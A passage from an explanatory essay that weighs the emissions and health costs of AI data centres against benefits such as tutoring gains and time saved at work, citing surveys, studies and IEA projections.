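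Ren and colleagues defend their method by arguing that an employer in effect rents part of a person's life, so the emissions from that part belong to the job. This is a reasonable way to divide existing emissions, but it doesn't predict how emissions change when a company adopts an LLM. They also acknowledge that LLMs are unlikely to simply replace people and that cheaper writing may lead to more of it.

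Oddly, the method also shrinks the LLM's energy advantage from 44-fold over an American to 3.4-fold over an Indian, only because the average Indian uses less electricity at home. Its numbers for the LLM are out of date too. A short chat now uses well under 1 Wh, while one of Hausfather's prompts to an agent uses about 150 Wh and causes 51 grams of emissions, more than the laptop does.

Comparing the quality of the work is more useful. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. It reports equivalent gains from the two kinds of tutoring, to within a quarter of a standard deviation. AI tutoring can therefore help students who would otherwise have no tutor. Tutoring them adds a little to emissions, and the benefit is what they learn.

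### Objections to weighing energy against benefits

A customer's willingness to pay reflects what the service is worth to the customer, but not the harm to people who breathe exhaust from a data centre's gas turbines. If the Southaven plant emitted the 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that the NAACP estimates, and each tonne did $100,000 of damage to people's health, the damage would total about $154 million a year, or about 11 cents for every 3 kWh the plant generates. The agents' user could easily pay 11 cents, but the payment wouldn't reach anyone in Southaven. This supports pollution controls and compensation more than it supports using less AI.

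Self-reported savings may also be far too high. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer than they did without it. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so that result is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed than they were then.

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 38,375 American adults. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, including 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more. Counting only those minimums, the average saving across all workers is nearly one hour a week. For 160 million workers at $30 an hour, that is worth about $230 billion a year. The 50 million tonnes of emissions from AI-focused data centres worldwide would cause $10 billion of damage at $200 a tonne.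 Even if nine tenths of the reported savings were imaginary, the remaining $23 billion would be more than twice the damage.

The same estimate is much less reassuring for investors. Leading cloud companies plan to spend $715 billion in 2026. That money buys several years of capacity, and the survey leaves out other countries and the use of AI outside work. Even so, AI is far less certain to repay its investors than to produce benefits that exceed its climate damage.

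Much AI use is trivial, including, as Hausfather admits, the axolotl-themed games he made with his daughter. Entertainment is still a benefit, and a prompt that produces 51 grams of emissions has to be worth only about a cent to justify them. The objection to trivial use applies more strongly to free services, because their users don't have to show that the result is worth anything. Providers can reduce this waste by sending simple requests to smaller models, which Hausfather estimates use five to seven times less energy per token. This doesn't require them to judge what people ask for.

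Data centres are already causing emissions, while the emissions AI might prevent are hypothetical. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of the IEA's 2025 report, says AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes by 2035, four times the 350 million tonnes the IEA now expects from data centres. But Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts the slow adoption of AI for cutting emissions with the rapid growth of AI-focused data centres. Oil and gas companies can also use AI to find and extract fuel more cheaply, which would raise emissions.

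There is no good reply to this objection, so it is better to leave the 1.4 billion tonnes out of the case for frontier data centres. Most of that cut would come from small models that don't need frontier data centres, and utilities and factories can adopt the small models whether or not anyone trains another frontier model.
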